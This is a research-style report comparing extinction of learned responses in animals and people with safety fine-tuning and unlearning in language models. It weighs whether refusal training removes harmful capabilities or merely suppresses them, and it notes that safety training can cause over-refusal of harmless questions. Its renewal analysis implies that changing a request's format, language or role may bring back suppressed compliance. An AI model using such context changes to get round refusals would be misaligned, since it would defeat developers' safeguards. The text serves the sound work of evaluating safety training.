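# Does safety fine-tuning suppress learned behaviour or remove it? Tests from extinction research

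## What extinction is, and what safety fine-tuning does

Extinction, in the psychology of learning, is the decline of a learned response when the expected event stops coming. A dog that has learned to salivate at a sound because food follows it will salivate less and less if the sound keeps coming without food. Experimenters have studied the effect for about a century, and much of their work concerns the fact that the response often returns. Developers of AI language models have a related problem when they train models to stop giving certain answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. If a model stops, they can't tell from that alone whether it has lost the ability or merely no longer shows it.

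### Extinction in animals

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested eight rats in a standard version of the experiment. On the first day, each rat heard a 20-second tone three times in a box, each ending with a half-second shock to the feet. The next day, it heard the tone 24 times in the same box with no shock. Rats freeze when frightened, which here meant not moving except to breathe and twitch their whiskers. During the last four tones, the rats froze 13 per cent of the time. A day later, they got two shocks without any tone. The day after that, when the tone played alone again, they froze for 54 per cent of it, although the tone hadn't been paired with a shock since the first day. Some of this may have been fear of the box, because these rats also froze more before the tone began than rats that had gone through a more gradual extinction.

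In this experiment, the tone is the *cue* (in textbooks, the "conditioned stimulus"), the shock is the *outcome* (the "unconditioned stimulus") and freezing is the *response*. The *context* is the surroundings where learning or testing happens, here the box. *Extinction* is the fall in freezing over the 24 tones without shocks.

This sort of learning, in which one event signals another regardless of what the animal does, is called Pavlovian. In instrumental learning, the outcome depends on the animal's own action. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* gives the example of a rat that has learned to run down a straight alley for food and stops once the experimenter withdraws it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner got his first extinction curve of this kind by accident, when a pellet dispenser jammed and the rat kept pressing its lever without getting food. Pavlovian and instrumental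 learning differ in their brain mechanisms, but Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) find the behavioural effects of extinction similar enough to treat together in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*. They list examples from mammals, birds, fish, insects and molluscs.

The term "extinction" goes back to the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes a lecture demonstration with a dog that had learned to expect food when a metronome ticked. The metronome now ticked for 30 seconds at a time, with two-minute intervals, and the dog got no food. Its saliva fell to 3 drops. Twenty-three minutes later, the same sound produced 6 drops, and the dog began to salivate after 5 seconds instead of 13. Macmillan's *Extinction and spontaneous recovery of conditioned salivation*, a textbook figure, plots another of Pavlov's series, in which the cue was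 meat powder just out of reach. The response was gone by the fifth and sixth showings and had partly returned after two hours.

Pavlov liked the word "extinction" because it did not imply any theory of the mechanism. The recoveries did show that extinction had not permanently destroyed the nervous connection, since the reflex could not then have come back by itself. Fatigue could not explain extinction either, because the salivary glands keep working indefinitely as long as food keeps following the cue. Pavlov also noticed that repeating the cue after the saliva had stopped made the extinction deeper, a "silent extinction beyond the zero". This extra depth showed up only in how long the reflex took to return, or how much it took to restore it. Two dogs that both give no saliva can therefore differ in how readily the reflex returns, and a refusal rate of 100 per cent likewise may not show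 how readily a model's earlier behaviour could return.

Later experimenters sorted the returns by what triggers them. *Renewal* is the return of an extinguished response when the context changes. Popik, Amorim and colleagues (2020), in *Shifting from fear to safety through deconditioning-update*, extinguished rats' fear in one box and saw it return in the box where the rats had been shocked. *Spontaneous recovery* is a return after time has passed, as with the metronome. *Reinstatement* is a return after the animal encounters the outcome alone, as happened to the eight rats above after two stray shocks. *Resurgence* is the return of an old response when the response that replaced it stops earning a reward. An animal that shows no return may still relearn the response with less training than it needed the first time, which psychologists call *savings*.

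These returns are a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Exposure therapy for phobias works by extinction. The patient faces the feared object, nothing bad happens, and the fear subsides. According to Anselme and Güntürkün, between 19 and 62 per cent of the patients who benefit later relapse.

They are also a problem for the simplest mathematical account of learning. In the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, a single number V stands for the strength of the association between cue and outcome, and each trial changes it by

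ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

where λ is the size of the outcome and α and β set the speed of learning. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. During extinction λ is zero, so V loses a fixed fraction of itself on every trial and heads for zero. Once it gets there, nothing in the model distinguishes a rat that has been through conditioning and extinction from one that never heard the tone. As Gershman and colleagues point out, such a model wrongly predicts that fear at a later test will be no greater than fear at the end of extinction.

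Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, describe two ways an animal could learn that the shock no longer follows the tone. It could overwrite what it knew about the tone, or it could store the new information separately, so that the tone means danger in some circumstances and safety in others. Because fear returns in so many ways, most researchers think ordinary extinction is mainly new learning, stored separately, that interferes with the old response and leaves the old association in place.

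### Training a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The *weights* are the function's adjustable numbers, billions of them in a typical model, and they store what the model learned in training. The *activations* are the intermediate results the function computes for a given text, so they change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same.

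Training a model means adjusting its weights. In *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. The next stage is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes this stage as refining the model "to follow instructions and achieve compliance".

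*Safety fine-tuning* is fine-tuning meant to stop unwanted behaviour. One form is *refusal training*, in which the model learns to decline certain requests. The developer may supply examples of harmful requests followed by polite refusals, or train the model on judgements about which answers are better. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) names three methods in common use: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer; direct preference optimization, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers; and constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the feedback. None of these methods is normally designed to delete what the model knows about the forbidden subject. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples made models refuse harmless questions as well.

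*Unlearning* has a more ambitious aim, which is to make the model lose particular knowledge or abilities. The examples of what it should lose are called the *forget set*. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the goal as a model whose output probabilities are as close as possible to those of a model retrained from scratch on the same data without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every deletion costs far too much, so developers use approximations.

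- **Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, moving the weights so that its text becomes *less* probable. The model gets no indication of what to produce instead, and the method often ends in gibberish or damages unrelated abilities. Developers therefore usually add ordinary training on a "retain set" of material the model should keep.
- **Disturbing the activations** is the idea behind RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It trains some of the model's layers so that forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random direction, while the activations for other text stay near their old values.
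- **Training on substitute answers** teaches the model to meet questions about the forget set with "I don't know", or with a plausible falsehood such as a wrong name.

Ren and colleagues classify these methods by their aim. They class gradient ascent as an attempt at removal, and RMU and the substitute answers as suppression, since those methods accept that the model may still encode the material and only try to control its output. But their survey also reviews a good deal of evidence that gradient ascent, too, may only suppress. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. This clearly suppresses rather than removes, because anyone who can detach the add-on recovers the original model, however well the model seemed to have forgotten with the add-on in place.

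### Side by side

| | Rats, tone and shock | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original learning | Three tones, each ending in a shock | Pretraining on text that includes the material, then fine-tuning that makes the model answer requests |
| Cue and response | The tone; freezing | A request; an answer that complies with it |
| Outcome | The shock | No exact match. The nearest thing is the training signal: the token that really came next, or the score an answer earned |
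| Extinction | 24 tones with no shock | Refusal training or unlearning |
| Context | The box and everything else around the tone | The wording, language, format and task around the request |
| Test | The experimenter plays the tone alone and times the freezing | The tester makes the request and counts the answers that comply |

In this report, "context" is used as in psychology, for what surrounds the cue. The request is the cue, so it is not part of the context. Machine-learning researchers use the word for all the text in a prompt.

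The extinction row fits worst, because extinction only withholds an outcome, whereas refusal training rewards a replacement response. Animal trainers also do this, in a method called differential reinforcement, when they stop rewarding a dog for jumping up and reward it for sitting. Resurgence, the return of an old response when its replacement is no longer rewarded, may therefore be a better guide to refusal training than the tone-and-shock experiments. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of the old answer, which looks more like punishment.

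Leaving a request out of the fine-tuning data does very little by itself to change how a language model responds to it. A rat learns when an expected shock doesn't come, because its prediction was wrong. A request that never appears in the data produces no such error, so any change in the model's response to it is a side effect of training on something else. The closest equivalent to true extinction is probably reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with an average score. Under that method, an answer that stops earning a reward becomes less likely, even if no one has specified a replacement.

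The comparison between extinction and fine-tuning is also loose when it comes to time. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Quirk in which groups of rats waited in their home cages for 0 to 14 days after extinction, and the groups that waited longer showed more fear. The effect of waiting can be small. In a companion experiment by Gershman and colleagues, freezing rose only from 24 to 28 per cent over a month. But a rat's brain changes during that month, while a deployed model with fixed weights doesn't change just because time passes, although its prompts may change and its developer may replace it or train it further.

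A model can also learn without any change to its weights. It can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt and apply it for the rest of the conversation, then show no sign of it in the next one. If a prompt produces an answer that the model had stopped giving, the tester has to ask whether the prompt revealed something in the weights or supplied the answer itself.

The original learning is also harder to pin down in a language model than in the rats, which had three pairings of one tone with one shock. A model learns a piece of knowledge from an unknown number of pretraining documents, and its tendency to provide that knowledge comes largely from later fine-tuning. Refusal training targets the tendency and unlearning targets the knowledge, so a test can show that one has returned even though the other was never removed.

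At least one difference between rats and models makes models easier to test. Testing a rat means playing the tone without a shock, which is also another extinction trial, so no one can test the same rat twice from the same starting point. Testing doesn't change a model with fixed weights, and a tester can make as many identical copies of it as the budget allows.

### Earlier comparisons

The most detailed existing comparison concerns learning inside the prompt. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, ran conditioning experiments on attention layers, the parts of a language model that link each token to earlier ones. In one design, DeltaNet, the layer keeps a running summary of the prompt and corrects it by the error at each step. Qiao shows that this correction rule matches the Rescorla–Wagner equation term for term. Extinction in DeltaNet erases the association, which cannot recover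 provided that later items don't overlap with the cue. The more common softmax attention keeps every earlier token available and looks them up by similarity, so the original pairing is still there after extinction, and small trained softmax models showed strong renewal when the old context returned. Systems that seem equally extinguished can therefore differ in whether they retain the association, depending on how they store it. Qiao limits the correspondence to associations formed while the model reads a prompt, and does not extend it to the slow training of the weights, which is how safety fine-tuning changes a model.

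Research on model weights has mostly borrowed from research on human memory. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) connects lost performance in neural networks to the old distinction between stored and accessible information, and cites Hermann Ebbinghaus's work of 1885. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likens its unlearning method to procedures in which people repeatedly stop themselves from recalling something, and to a variant of extinction that begins by reactivating the memory. The first comparison is slightly odd support for unlearning because, by the paper's own description, repeated suppression makes a memory less accessible, and the memory could still be intact. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) comes closer to the separate-storage account of extinction. It reports that some unlearning methods produce neurons that "acquire new knowledge to suppress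 the display of target knowledge" and leave the target knowledge in place.

A neuroscientist with twenty years' experience of training rats and mice has also made the comparison, in a LessWrong forum post that offers AI developers six lessons from operant (instrumental) conditioning. In the lesson on context, the author notes that a dog that learns to sit in a class at the park may not sit at home, and so recommends varying the prompts and scenarios in alignment training. The lesson on extinction is about losing good behaviour, rather than bad behaviour as in the case so far. A puppy learns not to jump up at people, but starts again when nobody enforces the rule at home. The author argues that the provider should keep repeating its safety training if users can alter a model's weights by fine-tuning it after release. The author had at first assumed that deployed models keep learning from their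 users, and revised the post on hearing that weights are generally fixed.

The worry has held up better than that assumption. Both *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* start from earlier findings that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data are harmless. The post would call this extinction, because the refusals faded when nothing in the new data rewarded them. But a model's readiness to comply may be like the puppy's jumping, an old habit that training had suppressed without removing. In that case, the refusals had been suppressing compliance, and it returned when the new training weakened them. A falling refusal rate is consistent with both explanations.

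## What would count as removal

*Removal* means that what a system learned no longer affects it, so the system is like one that never learned the behaviour. *Suppression* means that the system no longer shows the behaviour, but what it learned still affects it and can bring the behaviour back. The right comparison for telling them apart is a *never-trained reference*, which is an animal or model with a matching history except that it never learned the behaviour.

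No one can check every way old learning might still have an effect, so researchers use narrower standards. One requires only that the behaviour has stopped. Others require that the weights carry no information about the deleted fact, that the model match one trained without the data, or that it relearn the material no faster than a reference model never trained on it. The same model can pass some of these standards and fail others.

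### Four standards and two cases

In an easy case, a developer wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, and only documents in the forget set give that year. In a hard case, a developer has trained a model without permission on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model, and now has to undo their effect.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning researchers overuse the word "unlearning". One of their objections is that the usual evaluation only checks whether the model has stopped giving the expected answers to questions about the forget set. In the WHO case, a model that declines to answer passes this check whether or not it still has the date. A score of zero can even be evidence that the model has kept the facts. Over a long list of questions with two possible answers each, a model that has lost the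 facts should be right about half the time. One that is wrong every time must still have them to avoid the right answer so reliably. In the mathematics case, the model can refuse the problems in the unauthorised data and still use the skill it gained from them everywhere else.

Yoon and colleagues grant that in many products the main risk is exposure, and that reliably not giving the answer is then often enough. They object to calling this unlearning, because an answer that a model doesn't give under one set of prompts may come out under another.

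Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, look for the information itself. Imagine a second world in which the WHO began in 1949 and the training documents gave that year. If unlearning has removed the date, the weights it produces in the second world should not differ predictably from those it produces in ours. They can differ by chance, because training involves randomness, but no one should be able to work out from them which year the documents gave. Deeb and Roger write this as

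I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure and I the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Two equally likely years make one bit of uncertainty. If someone who has the weights can always name the right year, the mutual information is one bit. If the best anyone can do is 75 per cent accuracy, it is about 0.19 bits, and at 50 per cent it is zero. Removal can therefore be partial even for a single fact. An attempt to extract the date shows only the minimum information left, since a better attempt might recover more. For this reason, Deeb and Roger say their test, which retrains a model on some of the deleted facts to see whether others come back, cannot guarantee that the information has gone.

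Their condition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Any model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, so doing this isn't evidence that it has kept the deleted documents. The mathematics case falls outside the condition because a skill has no single answer that could have been different. Deeb and Roger accept that their evaluation does not cover abilities. They also accept that safety may not require removal, since making information very hard to reach could be enough. But testers find it difficult to measure how hard the information is to reach, and they tend to overestimate it.

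Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model, the goal that Ren and colleagues' survey also gives. Call the training data D and the forget set F. Exact unlearning yields the same probability distribution over models as training from scratch on D without F. The definition compares distributions because two training runs on the same data end with different weights. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by some stated amount. One version, borrowed from privacy research, requires that for every set S of possible results

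Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and that the same hold with the two models exchanged. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, no result can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier for one model than for the other.

Researchers can measure the distance between the two models' weights or between their outputs. The choice matters because the distance between outputs depends on which prompts they test. Two models can agree on all of those prompts and differ on others, in which case the retraining standard is only a more careful check of whether the behaviour has stopped.

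In the WHO case, a model retrained without the forget set would probably guess the founding year. A properly unlearned model should guess about as often and about as well, so a model that always refuses to answer fails this test. But if a document outside the forget set mentions the WHO's fiftieth anniversary in 1998, the retrained model may still answer 1948, and an unlearned model that does the same passes. It fails Deeb and Roger's condition, however, because its weights still contain the date. The results differ because the comparison with a retrained model tests for the influence of particular documents, while Deeb and Roger's condition tests for the fact, wherever the model learned it.

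Under the retraining standard, the unlearned model should also keep the ability to solve the harder mathematics problems if the retrained model can solve them. Otherwise it must lose that ability, however useful it is. Yoon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to poisoned data, which someone plants to make a model misbehave when it meets a trigger. The poison works through a general behaviour, so a check for memorised examples would miss it.

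The obvious objection is the cost of retraining. Yoon and colleagues reply that cost does not change what the word means, and that researchers can use a stand-in, such as a smaller retraining study or the last version saved before training on the forget set, if they say what it is. That seems fair, but a stand-in of a different size or from a different stage of training will also differ from the unlearned model for reasons unrelated to the forget set, so small differences will be hard to interpret.

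A bigger problem for safety work is that the retraining standard starts from a list of documents, while a safety developer usually starts from a list of things the model should not do. Someone has to decide, for example, whether forgetting how to make a bomb covers only the step-by-step instructions or the general chemistry as well. Until then, there is no forget set and no retrained model to match. Yoon and colleagues regard such aims as matters of policy and would call the methods suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment. They class even gradient ascent as suppression, where Ren and colleagues had classed it as an attempt at removal, because making certain outputs less likely does not guarantee a match with a retrained model. Even a retrained model might work out how to make a bomb from the chemistry it kept, so it could meet the standard for removal perfectly and still be unsafe.

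The remaining standard is speed of relearning. If a model needs less training to recover the WHO date than a reference model that was never trained on it needs to learn it, something has survived. This standard also works for the mathematics, because a tester can compare how much training the two models need without listing any facts. The reference is essential because, as Deeb and Roger point out, the number of training steps a model takes to recover information does not by itself show whether the information was hidden or gone. Some methods also make a model harder to fine-tune, so it could relearn slowly even if something had survived.

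### Two ways for a response to disappear

The Rescorla–Wagner equation can show why a response of zero leaves the question open. Its full version adds up the strengths of everything present, including the context, and each item i learns from the shared error:

ΔVᵢ = αβ(λ − ΣV)

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* points out that Rescorla and Wagner's original paper already included the context. Critics who say their model treats extinction as pure unlearning have usually left the context out.

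Suppose conditioning has brought a tone to a strength of 1 and the shocks now stop, so λ is 0. Let the learning rate αβ be 0.2. If the animal learns about the tone alone, the error on the first trial is 0 − 1 = −1, and the tone loses 0.2. On the second trial the error is −0.8, and the tone loses 0.16. The tone's strength keeps falling towards zero, which removes the learning.

Suppose extinction happens in a new box that is as noticeable as the tone, so its learning rate is also 0.2. The box starts at 0. The total prediction is still 1 and the first error is still −1, but the tone and the box each lose 0.2. That leaves the tone at 0.8 and the box at −0.2, for a total of 0.6. On the second trial, each loses another 0.12.

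| Trials without shock | Tone, learning alone | Tone, sharing with the box | Box | Total response in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.608 | −0.392 | 0.216 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The tone and the box always lose equal amounts, so each loses half of the total fall of 1. Once their combined strength reaches zero, there is no error and learning stops. The box has become a safety signal, which psychologists call a *conditioned inhibitor*, and it protects the tone's remaining strength from further loss. If the tone is then played in a neutral place, which has a strength of 0, the response returns at 0.5.

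Half the association remains, but the proportion depends on how quickly the strengths of the tone and the box change. If the tone's strength changes at rate a and the box's at rate b, the tone keeps b/(a + b) of its strength, which is two thirds if b is twice a. With equal rates, further extinction in a second new box would take the tone from 0.5 to 0.25, and a third would take it to 0.125. Extinction can also be faster when less of the association is removed. When both strengths change, the response falls to 0.216 after three trials, compared with 0.512 when only the tone's strength changes.

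Relearning speed can mislead in the same way if it is compared in only one setting. When the tone is paired with shock again in the extinction box, the total starts at 0, so the first error is 1. The tone and the box each gain 0.2, and the response on tone trials climbs from 0 to 0.4 and then 0.64. A reference animal with a new tone in a new box would follow the same curve, so the extinguished animal would show no savings, although half of its old association is intact. In a neutral place, the extinguished animal would start at 0.5 and have a clear lead.

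The worked example depends on what happens between trials, when the box is present without the tone. A box with a value of −0.2 predicts less than no shock. Under the original rule, the absence of a shock would then count as a small positive surprise, and the box's value would return gradually to 0. The tone would then have to lose the rest of its value, and with enough trials it would also reach 0. The revised model avoids this by never letting the total prediction fall below zero. In support of this assumption, Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla found that a safety signal kept its power to reduce fear after being presented repeatedly by itself.

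With small additions, the same account explains other ways the response can return. A single shock in the extinction box, without the tone, raises the box's strength from −0.5 to −0.3, and the tone then produces a response of 0.2 there. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* accounts for spontaneous recovery by proposing that negative strengths fade over time while positive ones last. If the box's strength fades from −0.5 to −0.2, the response rises to 0.3 without any new learning.

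That fading could also make repeated extinction more thorough, because each session would begin with some response left to extinguish and would further weaken the tone's learned association. An, Kim and colleagues (2017) report a consistent result in *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*. In the prefrontal cortex and amygdala of rats, they found mainly inhibition of the fear memory after a single extinction session, but with repeated sessions inhibition faded and erasure became prevalent. The result doesn't establish that safety signals fade, but it is a reason not to treat suppression and removal as an all-or-nothing choice.

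As Qiao notes, this rule for animal learning amounts to one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem, which is about the simplest case of the training that sets a neural network's weights. If all the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set share some feature, such as a chat format, that feature could take up part of the change, as the box does. A language model has many layers and does not simply add up its inputs, so this is only a possibility to test.

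### Separate memories and inferred situations

On the separate-storage view, more than half the association survives. Bouton (2002), in *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning*, develops this view, arguing that extinction gives the cue a second meaning and leaves the first intact. The cue becomes ambiguous, and context determines which meaning applies, just as people react differently to the word "Fire!" in a cinema and at a shooting range. For treatment, Bouton advises assuming that the original information is always available and finding ways to bring the second meaning to mind in every context.

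One finding favours this view over the idea that the box itself becomes a safety signal. If experimenters extinguish two cues in two different boxes and then test each cue in the other's box, fear returns, even though both boxes should signal safety equally well. The animal must have learned something about each cue in its own box. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain this if we treat each combination of cue and box as an extra cue with its own strength, but that addition leads to some wrong predictions elsewhere.

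Bouton's account is purely verbal and gives no rule for what counts as context. Time, mood, drugs and recent events can all qualify, so almost any return of fear can be attributed to some change of context. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) try to supply a rule in *The computational nature of memory modification*. In their theory, the animal assumes that a hidden situation, or *latent cause*, produces the events of each trial. Each situation has its own associations. After each trial, the animal estimates the probability that each known situation, or a new one, was responsible, and updates each situation's associations in proportion to that probability.

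With the tone again at a strength of 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, leaving out the shock lowers the strength to 0.8 if the animal is certain that the old situation still holds. If it gives the old situation a probability of only 0.1, the strength falls to 0.98, and most of the learning goes to the new situation. A large surprise therefore protects the old association, because it suggests that the situation has changed. A very small surprise also changes little, since there is hardly any error to learn from. Removal should work best when errors are large enough to learn from but too small to signal a new situation. The theory gives a reason why gradual extinction, in which shocks become rarer instead of stopping at once, left rats with less fear.

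Gershman and colleagues also derive spontaneous recovery from their theory. Before anything happens on a trial, the probability of a known situation is proportional to the sum of 1/(time elapsed) over its past trials. If there is one conditioning trial on day 0 and one extinction trial on day 1, the weights on day 2 are 1/2 for conditioning and 1 for extinction. Ignoring the chance of a completely new situation, the conditioning situation then has a probability of one third. On day 11 the weights are 1/11 and 1/10, and its probability has risen to 0.48. It approaches a half but never passes it, so recovery should grow with time but never be complete. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge a few experiments with apparently complete recovery, which their theory can't explain.

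| Account | Original association after extinction | In a different context | After a delay | After the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue alone loses strength | Gone | No return | No return | No return |
| The context shares the learning | Partly gone | Returns as far as the cue's remaining strength allows | Returns if the context's inhibition fades | Returns in the context where the outcome occurred |
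| Bouton's second meaning | Intact | Returns, because the second meaning depends on the extinction context | Returns, because passing time changes the context | Returns, because the outcome restores part of the original context |
| Latent causes | Intact or partly changed, depending on the size of the surprise | Returns if the surroundings suggest the original situation | Returns increasingly, but not completely | Returns, because the outcome suggests the original situation |

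Several of these accounts can explain the same response. A response of 0.5 might come from an association that has lost half its strength, or equally from a full-strength association tied to a situation that the animal judges 50% likely to be the current one. The amount of recovery is therefore a poor measure of how much of the original learning has survived, but any recovery beyond that of a never-trained reference shows that some has.

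### Attention layers that store things differently

The strengths in these theories are guesses when the subject is a rat, but Qiao's *Attention as Conditioning* studies attention layers whose storage rule is known exactly. Although its experiments concern memory within a prompt rather than learning in the weights, they provide a check on the standards for removal.

When Qiao ran the bare equations of DeltaNet, which overwrites by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, extinction removed 97 per cent of the response. One further pairing then restored only 1.06 times as much response as one pairing produced for a new cue, so there were practically no savings (faster relearning). Qiao also tested softmax attention, which keeps the earlier items, for renewal. Qiao paired a cue with an outcome next to one context token, presented the cue without the outcome next to another, and then tested it with the original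 token. Renewal was 38.8 per cent in one-layer models and 43.8 per cent in two-layer models, after allowing for what the cue and the context would have contributed separately.

Judging removal by the loss of the response would rank softmax and DeltaNet models in the wrong order. In trained one-layer models, extinction cut the softmax response by 94.2 per cent and the DeltaNet response by only 13.9 per cent. The DeltaNet response fell by 9.3 per cent even when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. But after Qiao paired the cue with a new outcome, softmax models retained about 68 per cent of the old association, while DeltaNet models retained 6.5 per cent.

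Weak extinction also undermines part of the case for erasure in trained DeltaNet models, because a response that has hardly fallen can't recover much. Of the 21 trained models with error-correcting rules, 18 showed no renewal beyond the separate effects of cue and context, but the three exceptions were among those that had extinguished most strongly. The algebra covers one layer with cues that do not overlap. Training produces overlapping cues, and a second layer adds other places to store what was learned, so a network may retain a response even if its update rule overwrites old associations.

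Qiao's search for spontaneous recovery shows that a test can easily create the appearance of recovery where there is none. Qiao used unrelated items in the prompt to represent the passing of time. Two-layer DeltaNet models at first seemed to recover by 8.11 per cent. However, some tests came later in the prompt than any position used in training, and the models also favoured whatever outcome had appeared recently, regardless of the cue. Qiao then kept the tests within the trained range and used a cue that the model had never seen as a baseline. Across 60 models, the largest average rise was then 0.29 per cent.

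The new cue served as a never-trained reference, but comparisons with it needed care. In some models, the gap between the responses to the extinguished cue and the new one widened by as much as 26.5 per cent, even though the extinguished response had not risen. The response to the new cue had fallen faster, so a tester who looked only at the gap would have wrongly reported a recovery.

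## Testing in a changed context

The simplest way to check whether learning has survived extinction is to test for renewal, by presenting the same cue in a different context. With a language model, this means making the same request but changing the format, language, task or role around it.

### Three renewal designs

Psychologists label renewal experiments with three letters, for the places where the animal learns the response, goes through extinction and is tested. In an ABA experiment, a rat learns to fear a tone in box A, stops freezing to it in box B and then hears it again in A. In an ABC experiment, the test happens in a third box. In an AAB experiment, learning and extinction happen in the same box, and the test happens in a different one.

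The boxes have to differ in ways that a rat will notice. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes a well-known experiment by Bouton and Ricker in which the boxes differed in smell, walls, the size and spacing of the floor bars, and the arrangement of levers and food cups. The simplest ABA design compares rats that change boxes with rats that stay in one box throughout. Both groups get the same tones and shocks, so if the rats that changed boxes freeze more at the test, it must be because of the change.

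If the box counts as a cue, the Rescorla–Wagner equation shows that the three designs measure slightly different things. Suppose training in box A has given the tone a strength of 0.8 and the box 0.2, and that tone and box change equally fast during extinction. If extinction happens in a new box B, the response starts at 0.8, and the tone and box B each lose 0.4. If it happens in box A, the response starts at 1, and the tone and box A each lose 0.5.

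| Design | Tone after extinction | Strength of the test box | Response at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| ABC | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| AAB | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

A third of the return in the ABA design comes from box A itself, where the rat got its shocks. A tone the rat had never heard would produce the same 0.2 there. The ABC design avoids this problem because the rat has never been shocked in box C. The rat might still be wary of any new place, so a careful experimenter also plays an unfamiliar tone in C.

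A learned response can also return in a completely new place. Anselme and Güntürkün conclude from ABC experiments, which test the animal in such a place, that leaving the extinction context is probably enough to bring the response back, without any reminder of where the animal first learned it. In their account, the surroundings play a minor part in the first learning, so the fear carries over to other places, but the animal learns much more about the surroundings during extinction, so that learning stays tied to them. Bouton's theory of the ambiguous cue also holds that extinction learning is tied to its surroundings.

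If an unwanted behaviour returned only in the setting where the model learned it, developers could concentrate on prompts that resemble the original training data. But if it returns whenever a prompt doesn't resemble the safety training, any unfamiliar kind of prompt could trigger it.

The AAB design is harder to interpret. Rats that learned and lost their fear in one box have frozen again in a new one, but Anselme and Güntürkün note that any violated expectation can make an animal vigilant. Renewal also does not always occur. In *Sex differences in the immediate extinction deficit and renewal of extinguished fear*, rats heard five tones without shocks in either the extinction box or a new one, and only the males showed renewal.

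### Renewal in people

Renewal also occurs in people, and the change of context can be small. In *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019) list changes of room or virtual-reality scene, and even being caffeinated. They give the example of a patient whose fear of public speaking goes away in the therapist's office but returns at work or school.

Anselme and Güntürkün attribute many relapses after exposure therapy to changes in context. They report that 19 to 62 per cent of patients relapse after first improving, but renewal accounts for an unknown share of these relapses. Patients change context when they leave the clinic, but time also passes and they may have a bad experience with the feared thing, both of which can contribute to relapse.

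Laboratory studies separate these causes better, but their results can depend on which response the experimenter measures. *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal* measured two conditioned responses in human volunteers, their expectation of the unpleasant outcome and changes in their skin's electrical activity, which reflect sweating. After standard extinction, the volunteers' expectations showed renewal but their skin responses did not. Renewal can only be tested once a response has gone. The study could not assess it after gradual extinction because volunteers in that group were still responding when extinction ended.

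Carpenter and colleagues also point out that the laboratory version leaves out a lot. Depending on the study, only 18 to 57.5 per cent of people with a specific phobia can recall an event that caused it. Others may have learned the fear by watching someone else or by hearing about a danger. Therapists therefore often don't know what context A was, and language model developers have the same difficulty with behaviour that comes from pretraining.

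### Extinction in several contexts

If extinction stays tied to its surroundings, carrying it out in several contexts should make the response less likely to return elsewhere, as the Rescorla–Wagner equation also predicts. Carpenter and colleagues report that varying the contexts and the feared objects has reduced this renewal both in the laboratory and after exposure therapy for specific phobias.

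The supporting evidence is uneven. *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* (2026) simulated the brain's fear circuits and compared extinction in one context with the same total amount spread over four. Spreading it over four led to less simulated fear in a new context. This result depends on the model's assumptions, so it is weaker evidence than a result in animals. *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating* (2026) did use animals, and found that mice froze less by the third day of extinction if the sessions took place in different contexts, although one of the two strains also froze more for a time. Freezing during extinction shows how well extinction is progressing, but a treatment can speed up extinction without preventing the response from returning elsewhere.

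An easier method is to bring part of the extinction context into the new one. A *retrieval cue*, or extinction reminder, is a neutral object present during both extinction and the test. *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal* cites successes with alcohol drinkers, but modest or null effects with people who feared spiders or public speaking. In one of the weaker studies, the reminders were an unusual pen, a neon-green clipboard and a white laboratory coat. The paper suggests that they failed because participants had not associated them strongly enough with the treatment. A system prompt that tells a model to be safe may work like such a reminder, so a tester should check how the model behaves without it.

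### Turning the designs into model tests

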